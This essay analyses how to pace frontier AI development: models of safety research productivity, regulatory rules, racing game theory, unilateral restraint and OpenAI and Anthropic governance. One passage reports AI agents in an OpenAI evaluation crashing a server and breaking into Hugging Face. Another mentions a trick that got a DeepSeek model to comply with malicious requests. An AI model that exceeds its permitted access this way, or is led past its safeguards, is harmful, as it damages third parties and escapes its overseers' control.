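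The company therefore has at most 18 + 12 = 30 months. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from running the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so the company must halve it about 5.8 times. Even with all its computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. (Twenty times the usual computing power makes the research less than three times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns.) The whole job takes at least

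5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months.

That fits into 30 months. But if safety research were half as productive, it would take at least 34 months, and no plan could keep both promises. Keeping both requires at least 57% of the fitted productivity.

The company also has to develop the model, so it needs somewhat more than the minimum. Gan's solution is to spend the first year entirely on safety research. By then the company has four times as much computing power, so it can follow the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. With this plan, the company keeps both promises if the productivity of safety research is at least 69% of the fitted value. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at exactly 69% and 2% at the fitted value, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario.

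### What customers lose

Customers get nothing for the 30 months. Gan measures their loss in service value, which depends on how good the models are and how much computing power serves customers. They lose all of it over the first two years but 13% over five years. The five-year loss is smaller because most of the value comes later, when models are better and computing power is more plentiful. At full speed, customers would receive nearly 14 times as much value in five years as in the first two.

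If the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as the fitted value, a plan that takes less from customers is enough. The company stops serving customers for seven and a half months, then gives them 39% of its computing power, with 40% for safety research and 21% for capability research. Customers lose 4.1% of five-year value and about half of two-year value, and the chance of catastrophe is 8% at the fitted productivity. The additional loss to customers under the other plan is partly insurance against safety research being less productive than the fitted value.

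The 13% counts the value of the service to customers, not company revenue. It is therefore a rough measure of what customers would lose if a regulator imposed the plan on the whole industry, but it greatly understates the cost to one company acting alone. A company that served nobody for 30 months would have no sales but would still have to pay for its computers. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, that would cost almost $100 billion, and Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling. The company's customers would also have moved to a competitor by then, if one were still open.

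The computing power for safety could instead come from capability research, an option Gan considers in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Customers would then keep their current share but wait longer for better models.

### What the results depend on

None of these results is a measurement. The AI Futures Project gave the 75% and 40% figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how hard alignment is. Gan describes his numbers as consequences of those judgements, not as estimates.

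The 75% starting risk is far above the medians of 5% to 10% in Grace's surveys, but Gan found that the plan needed the same productivity with starting risks of 25%, 10% and 5% when the ceiling was lowered in proportion. The plan would then cut a 5% risk to about 0.3%. At $1 million per life, that reduction is worth about $380 trillion to people alive today, or more than three years of the world's economic output. Customers would still lose 13% of five-year value, so the plan is less worthwhile when the starting risk is low, but it could still be worth adopting.

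The results are much more sensitive to the 40%. If the AI Futures Project had guessed that regulation would cut the risk only to 60%, Gan's method would give a productivity of about 3.6% a month instead of 8.3%. At that rate, no plan could meet both promises with the same ceiling. Someone who agrees with Lifland that alignment needs many more years should expect a low figure like this, and would have to accept either more danger or a longer delay.

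Gan also varied other assumptions. The table gives productivity as a percentage of the fitted value.

| Assumption changed | Below this, no plan keeps both promises | A first year of safety research is enough from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 69% |
| Development takes 36 months at full speed | 50% | 59% |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve | 22% | 64% |
| Half of safety knowledge stops being useful as models improve | 49% | 107% |

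The last row quantifies the worry about Amodei's bacteria. If half of what researchers learn from today's models doesn't carry over to the most capable ones, the plan fails even at the fitted productivity. Slower development makes both promises easier to keep, but it raises customers' five-year loss from 13% to 43%, because they get nothing for 48 of the 60 months.

Better evidence about safety productivity would therefore be valuable. If researchers could show that their work reduces the hazard at the fitted rate and that the knowledge carries over, customers would lose about a third as much as under the cautious plan.

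### Ceilings, pauses and fixed shares

The AI Futures Project proposed four ways to slow development. A government could order a temporary pause, during which all computing power would serve customers. It could set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. It could forbid companies from using models less than about nine months old for AI research. Or it could set a risk ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, and have outside experts assess whether companies stay below it.

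Gan compared versions of these rules, along with a pause that moves capability researchers' computing power to safety and a rule that takes computing power for safety only from customers. He set each rule to delay development by up to a year, except the customer-only rule, which causes no delay. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under each rule. In every column, the chance at full speed is assumed to be 75%.

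| Rule | Safety research as productive as fitted | A quarter as productive | Achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 60% | 80% |
| Pause, with capability computing moved to safety | 20% | 54% | 70% |
| More safety research at customers' expense, no delay | 46% | 68% | 75% |
| Pause, with all computing serving customers | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | over 99% | not given |
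| Only older models for AI research | 68% | 87% | 92% |

The risk ceiling does badly because the company ignores it until the hazard reaches the limit, around month 13, and then slows just enough to stay under it. By then the company has little time left to learn. With the same ceiling, the risk is only 2% if the company spends the first year on safety research. A monthly limit gives little protection by itself, since a hazard of 4.9% a month adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months.

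Minimum shares make the delay predictable but leave the risk uncertain, while a ceiling does the reverse. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value implies, Gan's original ceiling delays development by 25 months instead of 12, long enough for a rival to overtake. Minimum shares still delay it by only 12 months, but they can increase the risk if the research achieves nothing, because the company spends longer running dangerous models. A pause can help slightly even if the research achieves nothing, because computing power keeps growing while the company waits, and the company later passes through the dangerous stages faster. That benefit could disappear if moving faster makes each step more dangerous.

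People also disagree about when to slow down. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project preferred a well-run ceiling, partly because minimum shares add most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. It thought time was more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with alignment. Bostrom's plan to hurry first and pause once superintelligence exists relies on similar reasoning.

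Gan's results favour an early pause. Pausing for 12 months at the start, with more computing power for safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, because the knowledge gained protects every later model. From about month 16, pausing increases the risk, because the existing model is already so dangerous to run. Delaying the pause helps noticeably only if safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge stops being useful. Even then, pausing at the best time, around month nine, lowers the risk only to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Bostrom could answer that research on a real superintelligence might be far more than three times as productive.

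A regulator also has to be able to enforce the rule, and enforcing a ceiling means someone must judge how dangerous a model is. Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them for approval. Westover also compares waiting for proof of danger to braking only at the edge of a cliff.

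Auditors can check shares of computing power more easily, but they must still tell safety research from capability research. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish their safety work, including most of the code. A company that secretly used its safety allocation to improve capabilities would then help its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates limiting the computing power for capability research as about as good as banning the use of new models for that research, or slightly better, and suggests combining the two.

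Regulators could also adjust the pace as they learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this when people learn about a technology's dangers partly by developing it and partly by waiting. Going slowly now preserves the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. The paper proves that a speed limit that changes with the evidence works well even when the regulator doesn't know how a company learns or how much risk it likes to take. It leaves open where the limit should be, which for AI depends heavily on how productive safety research is.

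## Whether one company's restraint changes the outcome

Unlike a regulation that binds every company, one company's decision to slow down leaves its rivals free to carry on. The most common argument inside AI companies against unilateral restraint is that if they stop, someone less careful will build the same technology anyway. Anthropic has publicly made a version of this argument. According to Fudan University, Anthropic favoured a coordinated slowdown in a 2026 report but concluded that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less.

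The argument amounts to a claim that r, the share of a safety improvement that remains after rivals react, is close to zero or negative.

### Two worlds

To test the argument, compare the world in which a careful company stays in the race with the world in which it leaves. Suppose that the first superintelligence decides what happens to humanity. The careful company has a 40% chance of building it, and its system would carry an 8% risk of catastrophe. Its rivals' systems would carry a 12% risk. If the company stays, the overall risk is

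(0.4 × 8%) + (0.6 × 12%) = 10.4%.

If the company leaves, a rival is certain to be first and the risk is 12%. Staying lowers the risk by 1.6 percentage points, which is worth $128 trillion to people alive today if each life is valued at $1 million.

This assumes that the rivals would move as fast either way. But competitors copy each other's methods and hurry when someone gets ahead, so the company's departure might slow the whole field and leave more time for safety research. At the safety research productivity Gan fitted, two extra months would bring the rivals' risk below 10.4%, so the company should leave if its departure would slow the field by that much. If safety research were a tenth as productive, the delay would have to be about a year and a half.

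The company also has to be right about how careful it is. If its own system would carry an 11% risk instead of 8%, staying lowers the overall risk only to 11.6%. A slowdown of about two weeks would then be enough to make leaving better.

Most decisions concern a single release, and a company's restraint there often reduces the risk even if a rival releases anyway. If two companies have each built a model with its own 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, the total risk is about 2 in 100,000 if both release and 1 in 100,000 if only the rival does. The argument that restraint changes nothing is stronger when the danger depends on whether anyone offers a certain capability. If both models could help a terrorist design the same virus, holding one back only postpones the danger until the rival's release.

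Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model, Claude, and within hours OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the military's classified systems. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think the agreement leaves broad room for surveillance. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the military from getting frontier AI, though it did win the company some customers, since its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts.

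### Races in which danger deters nobody

Several mathematical models of AI races differ on what one racer's restraint achieves. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster.

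A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and each makes its best response to the others, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(e × n),

or zero if that number is negative. The table gives the results when μ is 1, including two cases where the teams know more.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team's capability is public |
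|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

If one of five bitter rivals dropped out, the risk in the first of the three information columns would fall from 80% to 75%. The replaceability argument implies the opposite. The teams in this model are all equally careful, so a departure reduces competition without removing an unusually careful team.

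The model also implies that companies could make the race more dangerous by publishing how capable their AI systems are, as OpenAI has begun to do. A leading company that sees a rival close behind has more reason to skimp on safety. But secrecy is also dangerous, because companies can't agree on limits to capability without sharing some measurements.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who could each launch a powerful AI. The winner takes everything, and a catastrophe hurts both equally. Say that launching costs $100 billion, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $10 trillion. If a safe AI is worth V, the expected payoffs are

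launching first: (0.8 × V) − (0.2 × $10 trillion) − $100 billion

letting the rival launch: −(0.2 × $10 trillion).

The catastrophe takes $2 trillion off both payoffs, so it doesn't affect the choice. Launching first is better whenever V is above $125 billion, but a launch has a positive expected value only when V is above about $2.6 trillion. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", where each player launches even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If it cost each player $20 trillion, the upper figure would rise to $5.1 trillion and the lower one would stay at $125 billion.

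The danger cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other launches an equally dangerous AI. If the rival instead launched later, with a 19% risk rather than 20%, waiting would save the first player $100 billion, and the V needed to justify a launch would double to $250 billion.

Tan also shows that players who think they are more careful than their rivals have an extra incentive to launch first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a player believes that its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, launching first reduces the damage it expects by $500 billion, so it would launch even if the AI earned nothing. The premium is largest for people who fear catastrophe most. Both players can believe that they are the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

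Tan predicts that even a serious accident wouldn't slow the race, because the prize for winning would remain. OpenAI's decision to pause parts of its development after the Hugging Face incident is some evidence against this, though a partial pause by one company falls far short of ending the race.

### Races in which holding back works

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about two countries that each choose between racing and pausing. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. One that pauses is less likely to win, but if it does, its superintelligence is safe. Pausing therefore changes the chance of catastrophe, so the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out when comparing the two choices.

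The formulas give the point at which a pause serves a country's own interest. The table shows that point for evenly matched countries, as the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the benefit of a safe win.

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival also pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
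| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each country wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. A country that is behind is harder to persuade. Under the assumptions in the first row, a leader with a 73% chance of winning would accept a mutual pause at 0.4, but its rival would accept one only at 2.8.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simpler rule. If the other side has agreed to stop, secretly building superintelligence is a bad bet when the chance of catastrophe is above 1/(1 + d), where d is the harm of catastrophe divided by the benefit of winning. This threshold is 10% if d is 9 and 1% if d is 99. A reader of the essay objected that leaders who expect superintelligence to cure ageing have an enormous personal reason to want it soon. They might choose a much lower d.

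Both results concern agreements. A company that acts alone is in the position of the country whose rival keeps racing, so it needs a much stronger reason to pause. Roussel and colleagues also assume that pausing removes all the risk, which may make it look better than it is.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. As more companies join, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

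In this model, if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, as the three economists explain in UChicago Harris (2026). Then r is greater than 1, because the company has reduced its rivals' risk as well as its own. Polborn had earlier found almost the opposite in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025). There, all players end up equally reckless, and only the most reckless one determines which levels of recklessness can last. A careful company could then change nothing by holding back.

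The models differ mainly on whether waiting makes the eventual system safer and whether rivals respond to restraint by slowing down. A company has some influence over its rivals' response, but a vague promise achieves little because rivals can't react to a delay they don't believe in. Partly for this reason, Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company and regards them as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

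### How much safety revenue buys

Companies also argue that holding back would hurt safety by reducing their income. A company with no customers can't afford to build frontier models or study them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue in late November at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion.

The effect of extra revenue on safety depends on how a company spends it. If a company spent another $10 billion on research and gave safety the 6% share that Anthropic estimated for one week in July, safety would get $600 million and other research $9.4 billion. Each dollar of safety research would have to make up for the danger created by almost $16 of other research. It might do so if safety work is very productive or much of the other research is harmless, but neither follows from the revenue alone.

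Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but makes the outcome safer only when there are few enough companies that success is still worth having. With too many companies for that, the extra resources make a catastrophe more likely.

A company could instead use its revenue to build a lead, then use that lead to work on safety. The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then pause for alignment research. CA23 expects the company's lead to be less than a month by then. Parekh's comparison, which scores the two companies' models equally, makes such a short lead plausible. A month of research would cut a 10% risk only to about 9.2% at Gan's fitted productivity.

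A short lead also weakens Anthropic's promises. Under its revised safety policy, Anthropic commits to delaying dangerous models only while it believes it has "a significant lead", Axios reported. If OpenAI keeps pace with Anthropic, that condition may never be met.

### The race to the top

Amodei's case for staying at the frontier rests more on setting an example than on money. He calls the strategy a race to the top. Its aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and let competition for staff, customers and good publicity spread them. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

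He admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite the company's mistakes, and says the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth a faster race to superintelligence. He also notes that the strategy can work from second place. Amodei concedes this but thinks it works less well there. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz grants that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

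In the earlier example, suppose the rivals follow the careful company's lead and reduce their risk from 12% to 10%. If the company stays in the race, the overall risk is then 9.2% instead of 10.4%. Its departure would make people safer only if it slowed the field by more than three months, rather than about two.

Other companies have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but it is hard to tell whether Anthropic influenced them. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that they may have been responding to the same regulatory pressure. Even CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, believes that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices and that commercial success has given it useful influence over policy. Neither kind of influence requires Anthropic to release every model as soon as it can.

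A company that believes the world is safer with it in front can also justify almost any step that keeps it there. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes this happening at Anthropic. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. Zarkesh, who joined in 2024 and left about two years later, doesn't doubt that its leaders are sincere, but sincerity is what produces Tan's saviour premium.

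### China and the length of the lead

Supporters of racing make the same argument about countries, saying that China will build superintelligence first if American companies slow down. The longer the American lead, the more delay this argument allows. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) put the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models.

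The American lead in computing power is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that China's Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China overall. This gap is one reason to think China would need longer to overtake the United States than to catch up with current American models. The AI Futures Project assumed that catching up would take about a year if American companies halted.

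On these figures, the whole American industry could delay by six weeks, and probably by a few months, without losing its lead. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would erase today's lead, so it would require either tighter controls or an agreement with China. The many years that Lifland thinks necessary would require an agreement.

The argument that a pause would let China win is much weaker when only one company pauses. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, so either could pause for six months without changing the American lead much. A company can't consistently claim both that an American rival would immediately take its place and that its own pause would let China win.

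China's progress also depends partly on American progress. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have stayed close by evading export controls and by distillation, training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. If all American companies paused for six months and Chinese companies, with nothing new to copy, advanced at half their usual speed, the American lead would shrink by three months instead of six.

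There are good reasons to worry about less careful Chinese developers. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. In one American government test that used a common trick to get around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse and are weaker evidence about whether a Chinese company would lose control of superintelligence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its Chinese competitors.

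*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) questions what a lead gives a country, since a slightly better model doesn't automatically bring military dominance, which also takes factories, energy and allies. Anthropic itself says that the competition has no finish line. If that is right, second place is worth something and the case for launching an unsafe system early is weaker. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that supporters of racing exaggerate what the winner gains, underestimate the risks and neglect the alternatives.

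### When the decision passes to governments

Suppose that five companies each have a model that would earn $10 billion from immediate release, with a separate 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. If one company holds back for six months to remove that risk, its customers move to rivals, who rush their next models and add back nine tenths of the risk it removed. Holding back then prevents an expected loss of $8 billion but costs the company $10 billion, so a company that compares the two figures will release its model, and the other four will reason the same way. But if all five hold back, no rival is left to add the risk back. Together they lose $50 billion and spare everyone else an expected loss of about $400 billion.

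Companies can use the replaceability argument, that a rival would release a similar system anyway, to excuse each release without showing that the releases are worth the risk. A company that sincerely relies on this argument should want a rule that binds its rivals too. It could also promise to stop if they do, and it would give up nothing unless they agreed.

Many people in the industry do ask for such rules. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan for pacing. IFP, an American think tank, notes that over 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. These requests needn't be selfless, since a rule that slows everyone lets each company be more careful without falling behind its competitors. But Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life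 Institute, told Axios that the companies created the race themselves by resisting regulation for years.

Karpf thinks Amodei shouldn't set the pace, because his company is winning the commercial race. That is a good reason to give the decision to someone else. Governments can help competitors coordinate, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without their support. Governments can also change what companies stand to gain from a launch. Tan suggests requiring a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it launches without an independent safety certificate. In the earlier example, a $1 trillion deposit would raise the value that justifies a launch from $125 billion to $375 billion. Sharing the prize would also work, but the loser would have to receive about 49% of it for the players to wait as long as society would want.

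Slowing China as well would take diplomacy. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to check that both sides follow them. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which falls far short of an agreement to slow down. President Trump has said he won't slow AI, and wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", as Mills reported.

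Until governments act, companies have to decide for themselves. Their rivals' behaviour is a fairly good reason to release a model whose dangerous abilities are already available elsewhere, but a poor reason to release one that adds a new danger or to refuse a delay that rivals might match. Kokotajlo went further, telling Mills that researchers who help scale up AI "are doing something wrong". Someone who thinks it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives won't be persuaded that it is acceptable because a competitor would have taken the same gamble.

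## Boards, charters and owners: who can put safety before profit

A chief executive who gives up $10 billion to make a model safer needs directors who will allow it, and in an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected safety and profit to conflict, so both companies adopted legal arrangements that weaken shareholders' control. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

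### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2018 it published a Charter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work better than people. In the Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

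This promise could make a race much safer if rivals believed it. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which two bitter rivals, who know neither their own capability nor each other's, face a 50% risk of disaster. If one drops out, the other has no reason to cut corners, and the risk in the model falls to zero.

Under its charter, OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI for OpenAI to step aside, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. A company that believes it is the most careful in the race may never decide that a rival qualifies.

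OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the promise to step aside as one of three safeguards against the company's own incentives. The other two were control by the nonprofit and a cap on investors' returns, which was meant to make it less tempting to risk a catastrophe for unlimited profit. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. Its April 2026 statement of principles leaves out the promise, Euronews (2026) reported. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

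OpenAI's promise to step aside still has some standing. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, wants OpenAI to confirm that it would still step aside and to explain how. Until OpenAI does so, the promise gives rivals little reason to slow down.

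### Why the board removed Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. No investor had a vote on the directors, not even Microsoft, which had put in about $10 billion. Three directors had resigned earlier that year, leaving six: Altman, Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director without warning.

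On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, who learned of it minutes before the public did. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no examples. An internal memo ruled out "malfeasance".

Many people assumed that directors who feared AI had dismissed Altman to stop him from rushing to sell it. This was plausible because the success of ChatGPT had divided OpenAI's staff over how fast to commercialise, and Altman was trying to raise billions for a chip business. Some reports also linked his dismissal to a secret breakthrough called Q*.

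The directors' later accounts are mostly about Altman's honesty. Sutskever had compiled a long dossier for the board that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern" of lying, including about safety. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, he testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board about the release of ChatGPT or his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

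A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate Altman's dismissal attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI never released a written report, so outsiders can't check the firm's reasoning, but its account of the board's motives largely matches that of the directors who dismissed him.

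The evidence for the popular story is therefore weak, because none of these accounts describes an attempt to block a particular model or release. They support a narrower claim, that the directors no longer trusted what Altman told them, including some of what he said about safety. That is still a serious problem for a board whose job is to put safety first, because part-time directors depend on the chief executive for information about the company.

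### Why the board lost

The days after Altman's dismissal are much better evidence of who controlled OpenAI. Investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and to colleagues who wanted to follow. By 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The staff had several possible motives. Employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was at risk. Toner said many also feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Others presumably thought the board had made a terrible decision and wouldn't explain it.

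Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner replied that this would be consistent with its mission. In principle she was right, since a nonprofit that exists to make AGI benefit humanity has no duty to keep its own business alive. But nearly everyone would probably have resumed the same work at Microsoft, a listed company with no nonprofit above it, so r, as defined earlier, would have been close to zero or even negative.

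Altman returned on 22 November. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. The directors had the legal power to choose the chief executive throughout, but they couldn't make anyone work for the person they chose. But a board that had explained a dangerous test result to the staff might have kept many of them on its side.

### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that plan in May 2025 and negotiated a compromise with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received 27%.

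The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI leaves the foundation with considerable powers:

- Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell its main assets or, with narrow exceptions, to issue new shares that carry a vote on directors.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
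- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money.

Before OpenAI's restructuring, its mission came ahead of profit in every decision. Not For Private Gain points out that the mission now comes first only in decisions about safety and security, and that the foundation no longer has sole power to remove directors.

OpenAI's rule, the last on the list, is unusually strong because it excludes profit from the decision. A company that weighs risk against profit would release a model with an expected loss of $8 billion if the release would earn $10 billion. OpenAI's directors should hold that model back unless it would bring other people benefits worth more than $8 billion.

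This doesn't give safety absolute priority, because the mission is for AGI to benefit everyone, including patients who would gain from a faster release. Directors could also argue that revenue serves the mission by paying for research, which would bring profit back into the decision. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions it classes as "safety and security".

The foundation has its own reason to care about profit. Its shares in the company, worth close to $200 billion, pay for its charitable work. If a release added $10 billion to the company's value, the foundation would gain $2.6 billion. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

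The attorneys general tried to limit this conflict. One of their conditions was that at least two foundation directors must stay off the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). One of these directors is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who warned of a loss of control, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

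### Whether the safety committee can stop anything

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter testified in 2026, however, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. But he didn't say how long the delays were or what they cost, so it is hard to tell whether the committee could win a dispute when a lot of money was at stake.

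The Hugging Face incident was a harder test. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

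Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. All the committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no sign that they have their own staff to help them oversee the company. The committee's power covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so in principle it could have stopped the evaluation, though it can only stop what it hears about in time.

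OpenAI's ordinary procedure also lets management decide first. Under the company's safety policy, an internal group assesses each model and advises Altman or someone he designates, who then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but its members would have to disagree with the people who supply most of their information, as the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had to.

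### Who can enforce the promises

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $44 million, sued Altman and the company in 2024. He accused them of breaking their founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety. The trial began in April 2026, and the judge ruled that existential risk was outside its scope. On 18 May the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had brought his claims too late.

The verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI kept its promises, so neither the company nor its critics can cite it as proof. The case put useful testimony on the record, including Sutskever's and Kolter's, but it set no precedent that donors could use to hold a laboratory to its mission.

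That leaves enforcement mainly to the two attorneys general. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, they agreed not to oppose the restructuring only on condition that OpenAI keeps its commitments, and they can go to court if it doesn't. The foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control. Enforcement by a public official is better protection than a private lawsuit, since an official doesn't need to have donated money or to sue within a few years of donating. But both attorneys general are elected politicians with many other cases, and they have no engineers inside the company.

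### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, states that the company must balance investors' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

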